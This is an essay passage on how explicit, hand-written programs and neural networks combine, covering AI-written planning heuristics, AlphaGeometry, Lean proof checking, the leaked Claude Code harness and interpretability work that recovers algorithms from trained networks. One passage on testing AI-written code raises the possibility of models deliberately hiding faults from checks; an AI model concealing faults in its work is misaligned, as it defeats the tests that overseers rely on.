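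That function was an improved version of FF, a standard method since 2001. Nobody had shown FF to the models during the run, and Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised it. A model trained on a field's papers can draw on its experts' knowledge without anyone interviewing them, which avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in a way that GOFAI's builders could not. This works best for knowledge that experts have already written down.

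### Schedulers and game rules

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, likewise has language models propose changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule reduces "stranded resources", such as idle processors in a machine that has run out of memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Beyer (2026) announced that AlphaEvolve became available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026. Customers supply a working program and a goal.

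Language models can also write the rules of a game as code, leaving the choice of moves to a search algorithm. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves, worked out the result of each move and recognised the end of the game. The researchers turned the records into automatic tests and sent failures back to the model for correction. Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero used, then chose each move after running 1,000 simulated continuations.

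They compared this with Gemini choosing moves directly. The program with search won or did about as well in nine of ten games, including three of the four that the researchers had invented so that Gemini couldn't have seen them before. A replication in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), whose experiments cost about $2 in total, got a similar result. At Connect Four, AI-written code with search beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

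These results support explicit search more than AI-written rules, because the direct player had no search program. Gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages with special cases, was the harder test of the rules. Even after 500 attempts at correction, the code predicted fewer than 80% of new moves correctly. It still did well against Gemini, but only because Gemini was very bad at the game. Newer models would probably write better code. But gin rummy has complete written rules that fit on a few pages, so it should be much easier to code than everyday life.

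Segerie and Gédéon mention a related success, in which AI-written code guides the training of a network. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, and the result looked better than anything they got from a scoring formula that had taken two hours to write. A later system, Eureka, had a language model write such formulas, and these outperformed formulas written by human experts. The formulas are short and readable, but a neural network trained with them still controls the robot.

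### Pictures drawn by writing code

By late 2026, language models were also producing good illustrations by writing code. An image model outputs a grid of pixels. A language model can instead write a description in a format such as SVG, which lists shapes and text:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="20" fill="orange"/>
<text x="30" y="90">KĀKĀPŌ</text>
```

Changing 20 to 30 makes the circle larger and leaves everything else alone.

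Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, describes asking Gemini 4 Neon for a 1970s-style poster about the recovery of the kākāpō, a flightless parrot from New Zealand. After the first version, Willison asked for a more realistic bird and sent back screenshots of text that didn't fit its frame, because the model couldn't see the finished poster. The final design was good, the population figures were correct, and anyone could edit every word and shape in an ordinary drawing program.

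Willison argues that image models still draw letters as shapes, so text is less consistent than with a real font, and that their pictures are flat, so users can't move one element separately. The models have become good at changing a picture on request, though small glitches can appear up close. Willison would still use them for photorealistic images, but prefers code for diagrams, posters, interfaces and game graphics.

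This is consistent with the claim that code can't deal with pixels, because drawing a parrot requires only one set of shapes that looks right, whereas recognising parrots requires a rule that covers every photograph of one. The poster is an explicit program, but Gemini, a neural network, designed it, and the knowledge of what parrots look like remains in its weights.

### Millions of AI researchers

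In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Rich Sutton whether the bitter lesson would still apply once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Patel took the lesson to be that researchers' hand-tuning works but can't grow as fast as computing power. With AGI, he said, "we'll have researchers which scale linearly with compute". He asked whether it might make sense for this "avalanche of millions of AI researchers" to be "doing good old-fashioned AI", and called the question left-field.

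Sutton doubted that the idea made sense. He said that if general methods had already produced AGI, "then we're done", and that if the AGIs weren't superhuman, the knowledge they put into a program wouldn't be either. Patel answered that superhuman ability comes in degrees, since AlphaGo could beat any human at Go and AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo. Sutton replied that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo by not using human knowledge. But he called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

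Sutton's point about superhuman knowledge is weaker than it seems, because a program can outperform its author if the author can test it. Stockfish's developers have shown this for years, and Gestrin and Seipp's language models did too when they wrote a better planning function than any they could have copied.

A bigger gap in Patel's argument is that AI researchers would use computing power that could instead train networks. A language model with ten billion weights needs about 200 billion operations to write a line of code with ten words or symbols. Training a network with a million weights takes about six operations per weight for each example, or 6 million in total, so the same 200 billion operations could train it on about 33,000 examples. Cheap AI labour makes explicit programming affordable, but it is worthwhile only if a line of code is more useful than training on those examples.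 It may well be if the program will run billions of times, or if 33,000 examples don't exist.

### From pixels to probabilities

Critics of Patel's idea have a more basic objection. A function that counts the palm trees in a photograph from a 4K camera takes about 25 million numbers as input. It should output a set of probabilities, because some trees are half hidden and some apparent palms may be other plants. The critics argue that any function that does this well will contain a huge table of numbers, however clever its author, so millions of AI programmers would just be slowly building a neural network by hand.

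They make a similar argument about meaning. Programmers might hard-code a passable chatbot with enough work. But people lie, joke and invent new ways to manipulate each other, and a program whose knowledge consists of tidy categories would be easy to fool with anything its programmers hadn't foreseen.

Technically, every neural network is an explicit program, because a few lines of code multiply the inputs by the weights and add up the results. The disagreement is about whether readable code could replace the table of weights. Nobody has proved that it couldn't, but the evidence from vision is discouraging, and Segerie and Gédéon used trained networks where pixels entered their system. The successes with planning and board games didn't require interpreting pixels, since their inputs were already symbols, such as "block 1 is on block 2".

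One reply is that many useful tasks provide too little training data. A robot in an unfamiliar house or an assistant in a new job may see only a few examples of what it has to do. A few cases can be enough to support a simple rule if it makes precise predictions, as the laws of planetary motion do. This is a good argument for explicit rules about orbits or accounts. It is weaker for robots, whose cameras also produce millions of numbers. Engineers found it extremely hard to hand-code how robots should handle cluttered objects, and even their simplest workable methods required a great deal of linear algebra and calculus. Learned systems have since given impressive demonstrations of tasks like putting away groceries. A robot could still use explicit rules to decide what to do, but as part of a hybrid system with a neural network for vision.

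Another reply is that although classical logic can't handle fuzzy categories, different mathematics might. Explicit programs can calculate with probabilities, so fuzziness alone needn't rule them out. AI researchers might, for example, notice that a network does addition with a clumsy collection of tricks, work out a better method and put it in. Improving a system this way would take a great deal of reasoning, which large numbers of AI researchers could supply. No one knows whether such a mathematics exists. Each mechanism in a network might serve so many purposes that changing it breaks something else, or it might involve too many quantities for anyone to reason about. Even if neither is true, further training might always take fewer resources than improving the network by reasoning.

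### Would anyone be able to read it?

If AI programmers did write Segerie and Gédéon's 100 million lines, reading them would take surprisingly little work. At 200 lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year, one careful reading would take 250 person-years, an eighth of the work that went into Cyc.

Understanding how the parts affect each other would be much harder. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs, and XCON's maintainers already had trouble with a few thousand rules. Programmers manage large software projects by dividing the code into modules with clear tasks, so that they can fix one without knowing the rest. No one understands all of macOS, but Apple's engineers can find a particular fault. This works because they can specify what each module should do, but nobody can write such a specification for a module that recognises sarcasm.

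Tests can replace some of the reading. Segerie and Gédéon admire SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that rate, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests. Only AI could write and check that many, so the safety of the readable program would depend partly on neural networks that nobody can read. Segerie and Gédéon's plan assumes that these models won't deliberately hide faults, and they think people probably overestimate the risk that the models would.

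Even short AI-written programs can be hard to understand. Gestrin and Seipp describe two of their evolved functions as interpretable and a third as "difficult to parse". The third multiplies each distance to the goal by two other factors, one of which includes a number divided by 4, and adds several more terms. A reader can see what the code calculates, but not why it divides by 4 instead of 3. Pereira and colleagues note that unrestricted Python is harder to interpret and verify than simpler formats, such as a weighted sum of fixed features.

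There is a similar disagreement about AlphaEvolve. Google DeepMind says that the scheduling rule is easy to interpret, debug and predict. *ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a competing system, calls the same rule a black box, along with AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying matrices, a list of coefficients that nobody can explain. The two may be using different standards of explanation. Engineers can follow each step of a short rule, and mathematicians can check that the coefficients give the right answer, without knowing why the search arrived at either. Following the steps is usually enough to fix a fault in a data centre, but predicting how a program will behave in untested situations often requires knowing why it works.

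## Networks joined to explicit programs: geometry provers, proof checkers and Claude Code

Most of the programs in the last section ran without the language model that had produced them. In a hybrid such as Stockfish, the network and the explicit program work together every time someone uses the system. Gary Marcus, who wrote the Cyc proposal with Lenat, argues that symbolic AI has already made its comeback through hybrids. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that networks need a lot of data, can't guarantee that an answer obeys a rule, and get worse when conditions differ from those in training. It says explicit reasoning could help with all three problems, and that hybrids are probably necessary for further progress, though not sufficient.

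Small experiments support them. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a system by the researcher Jiayuan Mao that answers questions like "is the rubber object behind the green object?" A network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations. A network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The hybrid needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, cites another hybrid that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the neural system it was compared with, but admits that it was built for one purpose. His larger claim is about the most capable systems, where it matters what the explicit part does.

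### AlphaGeometry: an engine that deduces and a network that suggests

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, proved geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Its symbolic engine used forward chaining, like XCON. It applied rules such as "if the three sides of one triangle equal the three sides of another, their angles are equal too" to the known facts until they produced no new facts. A second component did the algebra of angles, lengths and ratios.

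Such an engine gets stuck when a proof needs a point or line that isn't in the diagram. It can't try every possible addition, because there are infinitely many. AlphaGeometry's network, a small language model, suggested what to add. Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC, and suppose the engine has to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. (A real engine would have this as a rule, but it makes a short example.)

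1. The engine applies its rules to AB = AC and finds nothing useful.
2. The network suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine notes that BD = DC, that AB = AC, and that triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. All three sides match, so the angles match.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal, and the proof is complete.

If the suggestion had been useless, the engine would have found no proof and the network would have suggested something else. A bad suggestion could waste time but couldn't lead the engine to prove something false.

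The engine also supplied the network's training data. DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, none written by people. About 9 million of the proofs needed an added point or line.

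The test was 30 olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine and network) | 25 |
| Wu's method alone, as DeepMind reported it | 10 |
| Wu's method alone, in a later test | 15 |
| Engine and Wu's method, no network | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 |
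| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |

AlphaGeometry's network has no score of its own because it only made suggestions. The rows on Wu's method mostly come from Shiven Sinha and colleagues, who revisited the older method a few months later. The mathematician Wu Wen-Tsun developed it in the 1970s. It gives the points coordinates and turns each fact into a polynomial equation. For example, "P is 5 units from the origin" becomes x² + y² − 25 = 0. It then repeatedly divides the polynomial for the conclusion by those for the premises. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line.

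Sinha and colleagues found that Wu's method solved half of the problems, and that combining it with DeepMind's symbolic engine solved 21 on a laptop, with five minutes per problem. The network therefore seems to add 11 problems compared with DeepMind's engine alone, but only four compared with the best purely symbolic system. Wu's method doesn't produce a proof that a person can follow, and 30 problems is a small sample. Still, GOFAI was much better at olympiad geometry in 2024 than almost anyone had realised, mainly because nobody had combined the old methods.

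AlphaGeometry 2, which had a better language model and a faster engine, solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 27. In July 2025, Gemini Deep Think, a general language model from Google, reached the gold-medal standard on the whole Olympiad, including that year's geometry problem. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English without a geometry engine, so the network did the deductions as well as suggesting the points.

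### Lean: a checker that doesn't need to trust the prover

A person has to check a proof written in English. That is manageable for an olympiad problem, but a network can produce a hundred pages with one subtle mistake. Mathematicians therefore increasingly have the network write its proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

Here is a complete Lean proof that if "p and q" is true, so is "q and p":

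```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the theorem, in which p and q are any two statements, h is a proof of "p and q", and the goal is "q and p". The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "q and p" as a pair, with a proof of q first and a proof of p second. The checker confirms that the right half of h proves q and the left half proves p, and accepts the pair.

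If a network mistakenly writes ⟨h.left, h.right⟩, the checker rejects it because the first item proves p where the goal requires a proof of q. The result does not depend on how plausible the line looks or what probability the network assigned to it.

Long proofs work the same way. People and networks usually write them with "tactics", programs that fill in routine steps, but each tactic has to output a proof in the basic form above. A small piece of code called the kernel then checks the whole proof, so a mistake by the network or a bug in a tactic normally leads to a rejection. The kernel could also have a bug, but it is short enough for experts to examine closely, and people have written independent checkers.

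The main remaining risk is proving the wrong statement. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore not mean what a reader assumes, and the kernel can't detect the mismatch because it only checks the proof against the formal statement. A proof can also rest on an extra assumption, though Lean will list those on request.

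Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case, because the statement fits on one line: if n is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The proof that Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, partly with Richard Taylor, fills well over a hundred pages and relies on a much larger body of earlier work. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started a project to put it into Lean and planned to spend five years just reducing it to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

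Human mathematicians had supplied the main ideas, networks turned them into formal steps, and the kernel checked that each step was valid. Because of that check, anyone who wants to trust the result has to read the one-line statement and check its definitions and assumptions, but doesn't have to read the agents' work. The explicit part of this system did less than AlphaGeometry's. It checked the proof and supplied some routine steps, while the networks did nearly all of the reasoning.

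Lean also has a large hand-written knowledge base, the Mathlib library, which volunteers have built over years. Mathlib has mostly avoided the troubles of XCON and Cyc. A new theorem can't make an old one false, since mathematical theorems have no exceptions. If someone changes a definition, the checker identifies every proof that no longer works, a check that Digital's maintainers lacked for XCON's rules.

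### Claude Code and the 3,167-line function

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Its work follows a simple loop:

1. The program sends the language model the user's request, information about the project and a list of tools.
2. The model answers, often by asking to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the project's tests.
3. The program checks whether this is allowed, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
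4. The loop repeats until the model has nothing more to run.

Programmers call everything around the model the "harness". According to *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), Anthropic's documentation uses the word for Claude Code itself.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness's source code. In *Claude Code source code leaked*, akitaonrails (2026) counted 512,000 lines in 1,900 files and quoted Anthropic attributing the leak to "human error in release packaging". The leak didn't include the model's weights.

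Marcus saw Claude Code as proof that hybrids had won. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line "kernel" in the file print.ts, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He described it as largely one big IF-THEN conditional that McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised at once. In a post on X, he added that the system had 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic", though he conceded that the symbolic code was "a mess".

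*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis that classed only 1.6% of the harness's code as AI decision logic, with the other 98.4% going to safety controls, tool management and similar jobs. But lines of code are a poor measure of how much of the reasoning the model does, because its knowledge is in its weights, which the line count leaves out.

The tasks that the 486 branches handle are more damaging to Marcus's argument. He took the figures from Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a scathing essay about the quality of the code. It lists what the function does: running the agent, limiting the rate of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plug-ins, switching models and recovering from interruptions. These are ordinary software chores. XCON's rules contained knowledge about fitting computers together, but a rule about logging in to Amazon contains nothing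 about how to fix a bug. Print.ts also may not be the centre of the program. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* (0xlumos) and *Claude Code Exposed* (bits-bytes-nn, 2026) both put the main loop in another file, query.ts, which has 1,729 lines.

People also didn't write most of the harness by hand. Tech Trenches quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's lead engineer, as saying in March 2026 that "Claude Code is 100% written by Claude Code". Even if that is exaggerated, a neural network produced much of this explicit program, which makes it an unusual example of the symbolic AI that McCarthy championed.

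Critics also objected that if any conventional code around a model makes a system neurosymbolic, ChatGPT was neurosymbolic from the start, because it had to check users' passwords. The field has no agreed definition of the term. In their survey, Mättas, Järv and Tammet count a system as neurosymbolic only if symbolic structures take part directly in learning or inference, and exclude systems that merely use outside tools. Belle and Marcus include language models that call a code interpreter, but say in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

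Marcus has a better argument than the one about print.ts, because some of the harness does affect how the model goes about a task. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes how Claude Code guides work through fixed phases, from research to verification, and restricts what its sub-agents can do. If Claude Code is good because of this structure, the same model should do much worse without it.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran that comparison. They put seven language models into Claude Code, into another full-featured harness called OpenCode, and into mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model one tool, a command line, and does nothing to manage long conversations. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and feature requests with automatic tests. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by chance. Here are three of the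 models on the 45 hardest tasks, with repeat runs separated by commas:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

Changing the model can more than triple the score, while changing the harness usually makes little difference. On a larger set of 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Switching harnesses changed the outcome of about 13% of the hard tasks, as did rerunning the same harness.

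There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses on the larger set, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A harness can therefore raise or lower a model's score, but adding more symbolic code didn't reliably raise it.

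This is strong evidence against the claim that Claude Code is good because of its half a million lines. It doesn't show that a model could manage without explicit software, because mini-SWE-agent still has a loop and a command line, which lets the model run compilers and tests. Those tools matter a lot, because a failing test gives the model exact information about its mistake, much as Lean's checker does, though tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The experiment also used newer models than the ones Marcus was writing about, and weaker models may have needed more guidance.

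### The AAAI survey

Marcus's belief in hybrids was common among AI researchers in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and got 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Scientific American reports that the "vast majority" of respondents said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence.

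AAAI (2025) also asked people to estimate the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques "required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. The most often quoted result, reported in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That question was about scaling, so someone who expected a new kind of neural network to succeed could have given the same answer as Marcus.

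The phrase "50% symbolic" is hard to interpret. Claude Code is over 98% conventional software by lines of code, but nearly all of its knowledge of programming is in the model. The respondents also defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 23.7% thought it required a formal system and solver, and 37.4% thought it required guaranteed correctness. Just over 55% of the sample chose to answer the reasoning questions, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research, so people with a stake in the answer were probably overrepresented. The survey came before Gemini's gold-medal performance and the computer-checked proofs of 2026.

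Some well-known researchers disagreed with the majority. Sutton told Scientific American that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element was "probably a mistake", and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with how networks learn. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thought the argument was a distraction and said, "I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

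### Which hand-written parts survive

Explicit checks have survived best, and not only in mathematics. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, went through 50 recorded conversations in which a 2025 language model, Qwen3-Max, acted as an airline's customer-service agent. It failed in seven. In one, a customer wanted to cancel a booking made more than 24 hours earlier, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The model compared the dates but not the times and let the cancellation through. A programmer could prevent this by having the cancellation tool refuse unless

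```
time_now - time_booked <= 24 hours
```

or one of the policy's other grounds for cancelling applied. Two more of the seven failures were similar mistakes about written policy. Newer models probably make fewer of them, but the check costs almost nothing and works with any model. As with a bank's lending rules, the policy was already written down.

Other failures were harder to write a rule for. The model twice passed a customer to a human agent unnecessarily. In another conversation it had to work out which flights a customer's assistant had booked by mistake, and it apparently cancelled three instead of two. An explicit check could confirm that each cancellation was allowed, but not that the customer wanted it.

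Hand-written search has survived where moves are exact and take little computation to try, as in chess and classical planning. In mathematics, neural networks have taken over much of the work of choosing what to try next. Compilers, calculators and databases are as useful as ever, and language models are now among their heaviest users.

Hand-written knowledge has done much worse outside mathematics. Large stores of plain facts remain in use, such as Google's Knowledge Graph, which holds more than 500 billion, according to Scientific American. But these are facts like dates and places, and software collected most of them from existing sources. Neither Claude Code nor Gemini Deep Think relies on anything like Cyc's rules about what people want or how objects behave. Kaelbling said of Cyc that turning common sense into maths is "almost surely a bad idea".

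Networks have mostly taken over judgement too. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems using learned suggestions for which points to add, while hand-written rules solved 18. Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation. But the leaked Claude Code source contained one small hand-written rule for judging whether a user was frustrated. It looked for a few swear words and for "horrible", "awful" and "terrible", much like Graham's spam rule about "click". Programmers made fun of this, since Anthropic had a language model that could do it far better. A keyword list is faster and cheaper, though, and a wrong answer matters little.

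## Recovering explicit programs from trained networks

The hybrids in the last section still relied on networks whose weights nobody could read. But a network that often suggests useful points for a geometry proof must contain some method for choosing them. If researchers could work out such methods and write them as code, they would have explicit programs without anyone having to think up the rules. Some people expect that this would let AI improve itself very quickly. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and its clearest successes are with small networks that do simple tasks.

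### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is one full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right.

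Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles:

1. A table of weights stores the sine and cosine of wa for the first number, a, and of wb for the second, b. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, so 150 and 37 have the same sine and cosine.
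2. The middle layers find the sine and cosine of the combined angle from two trigonometric identities:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives every possible answer c a score:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The sine and cosine of wc are fixed numbers for each c, so they can be weights in step 3, which is an ordinary weighted sum. A cosine is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

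The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the scores. For 100 + 50, if every frequency counts equally, three of the possible answers score as follows:

| Frequency k | 37 (right) | 38 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. At k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, but the other frequencies lower its total to well below 5.

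Any correct method of addition gives the same answers, so Nanda and colleagues had to check that the network used this one. The table of weights for the input numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, five of which mattered in later layers. The weights leading to the output matched the sines and cosines of step 3 with an error of less than 0.55%. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula based on waves of a single frequency.

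They then altered the network. Replacing the output of those 433 units with the formula raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. This last result is probably the most convincing, because the network did better with only the proposed method left.

The method is an odd way to add. Judging by its layer sizes, the network does about 277,000 multiplications for each answer. Ordinary code using the same method, with the sines and cosines stored in a table, would need 20 multiplications for step 2 and 1,130 for step 3.

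| Version | Arithmetic for one answer |
|---|---|
| The trained network | About 277,000 multiplications, and a similar number of additions |
| Its method rewritten as code | 1,150 multiplications, and some additions |
| `(a + b) % 113` | One addition and one remainder |

Translating the network faithfully removes more than 99% of the multiplications, but the result is still far slower and harder to understand than the one line of code a programmer would have written. The network probably uses waves because it has no built-in remainder operation and waves repeat by themselves. Recovering a program would be more valuable where nobody knows a simple one, but recognising what the network was doing would also be harder.

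Not every network contains a neat method to recover. In this one, the trigonometric method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and a training penalty on large weights later removed them. Without that penalty or something similar, the network never learned to add pairs it hadn't seen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that training settings also affect which method a network learns, even for this one task.

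### Automatic translation into code

Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger networks would need automated methods. Two papers from early 2026 make some progress towards such methods. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small trained transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Grids of numbers still specify some of the operations, so the translations are not entirely code. *Weights to Code* (2026) changes the network instead. Its "Discrete Transformer" moves from softer choices to all-or-nothing ones during training, so that an extraction program can turn each part into a step of code. This makes translation easier, but it can't help with networks already trained in the usual way.

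AI agents have also translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two agents had to write an equivalent program from the weights alone, without running the network or simulating the game. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a program that matched the network in every game state.

But another AI model, Astra, had designed that network's strategy and set its weights directly, without training. Astra used only 4% of the weights, with values of up to 1,000 that switched units fully on or off. A network that learned Breakout by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, and their typical size was 0.08. Tables of weights can therefore be quite readable if they started out as a program. Trained weights are harder to read because training does not reward keeping unrelated steps apart or rounding values off.

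### Symbols inside a language model

Nobody has translated a whole language model in this way, but researchers can ask the more limited question of whether the information inside a model has the structure of symbols. At each layer, a language model represents every word of its input as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to replace these vectors with the output of an equation built from symbols.

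The equation has to keep track of word order. If a model simply added up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", the result would be the same for "dogs chase cats". The equation therefore pairs each word with a role, such as subject or object:

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f stands for a word and each r for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which produces a small table. W and b convert the sum of these tables into a vector of the right size. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences then look like this before W and b:

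| | Words added together | First column of the table | Second column of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

With role vectors this simple, the subject goes in the first column and the object in the second. In practice the vectors are much longer and the roles overlap, so the structure isn't visible in the numbers, but a network can still separate the roles.

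McCoy and colleagues chose the roles, then used training to find the numbers in the equation that brought its output as close as possible to the network's vectors. They replaced the network's vectors with the equation's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

The method worked on small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters. The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks from four domains. In arithmetic, the model worked out problems such as 7 + −6 × 3. In logic, it chose the conclusion that followed from two premises, and in computing, it predicted the output of short Python functions. The three language tasks were rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense and as questions. With its own vectors, the model scored 76% in logic and at least 94% on the other tasks. With the equation's vectors, its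 average score was within 2.36 percentage points of the original on every task.

The match is close, but the equation describes only the format in which the model stores a problem, not a program that solves it. It supplied the vectors for the problem itself at every layer, while the fixed instructions kept their original vectors and the network still produced the answer. In 7 + −6 × 3, for example, the equation recorded which number was in which position, but the network had to multiply and add. The roles came from a parser that the researchers had defined by hand for each task, so the equation didn't determine which noun was the subject. W is also a large table of learned numbers. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

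The model seems to use this format. McCoy and colleagues edited its vectors by subtracting the equation's term for one word in one role and adding the term for another. In −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, and the answer changed from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" to the economists, and the model behaved as if the input were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended new answer 90.3% of the time on average. Changing a word's role worked much less well when they edited only that word's vectors, so the model apparently spreads information about structure over the vectors of several words.

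These results lend some support to Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, since this model appears to have something close to symbols even though nobody built them in. McCoy and colleagues argue more cautiously that networks approach symbol systems without becoming them. They think the differences may be noise, or may be what lets networks handle the fuzzy side of language. The experiments can't settle this because all six tasks have an obvious symbolic structure, and nobody knows what roles to look for in a less structured task such as recognising sarcasm.

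### What single neurons do

Another way to read a network is to label each of its neurons, the individual units in its layers, with the concept it represents. Until recently, most researchers had given up on this because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that network instead.

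In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been largely a mistake. Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

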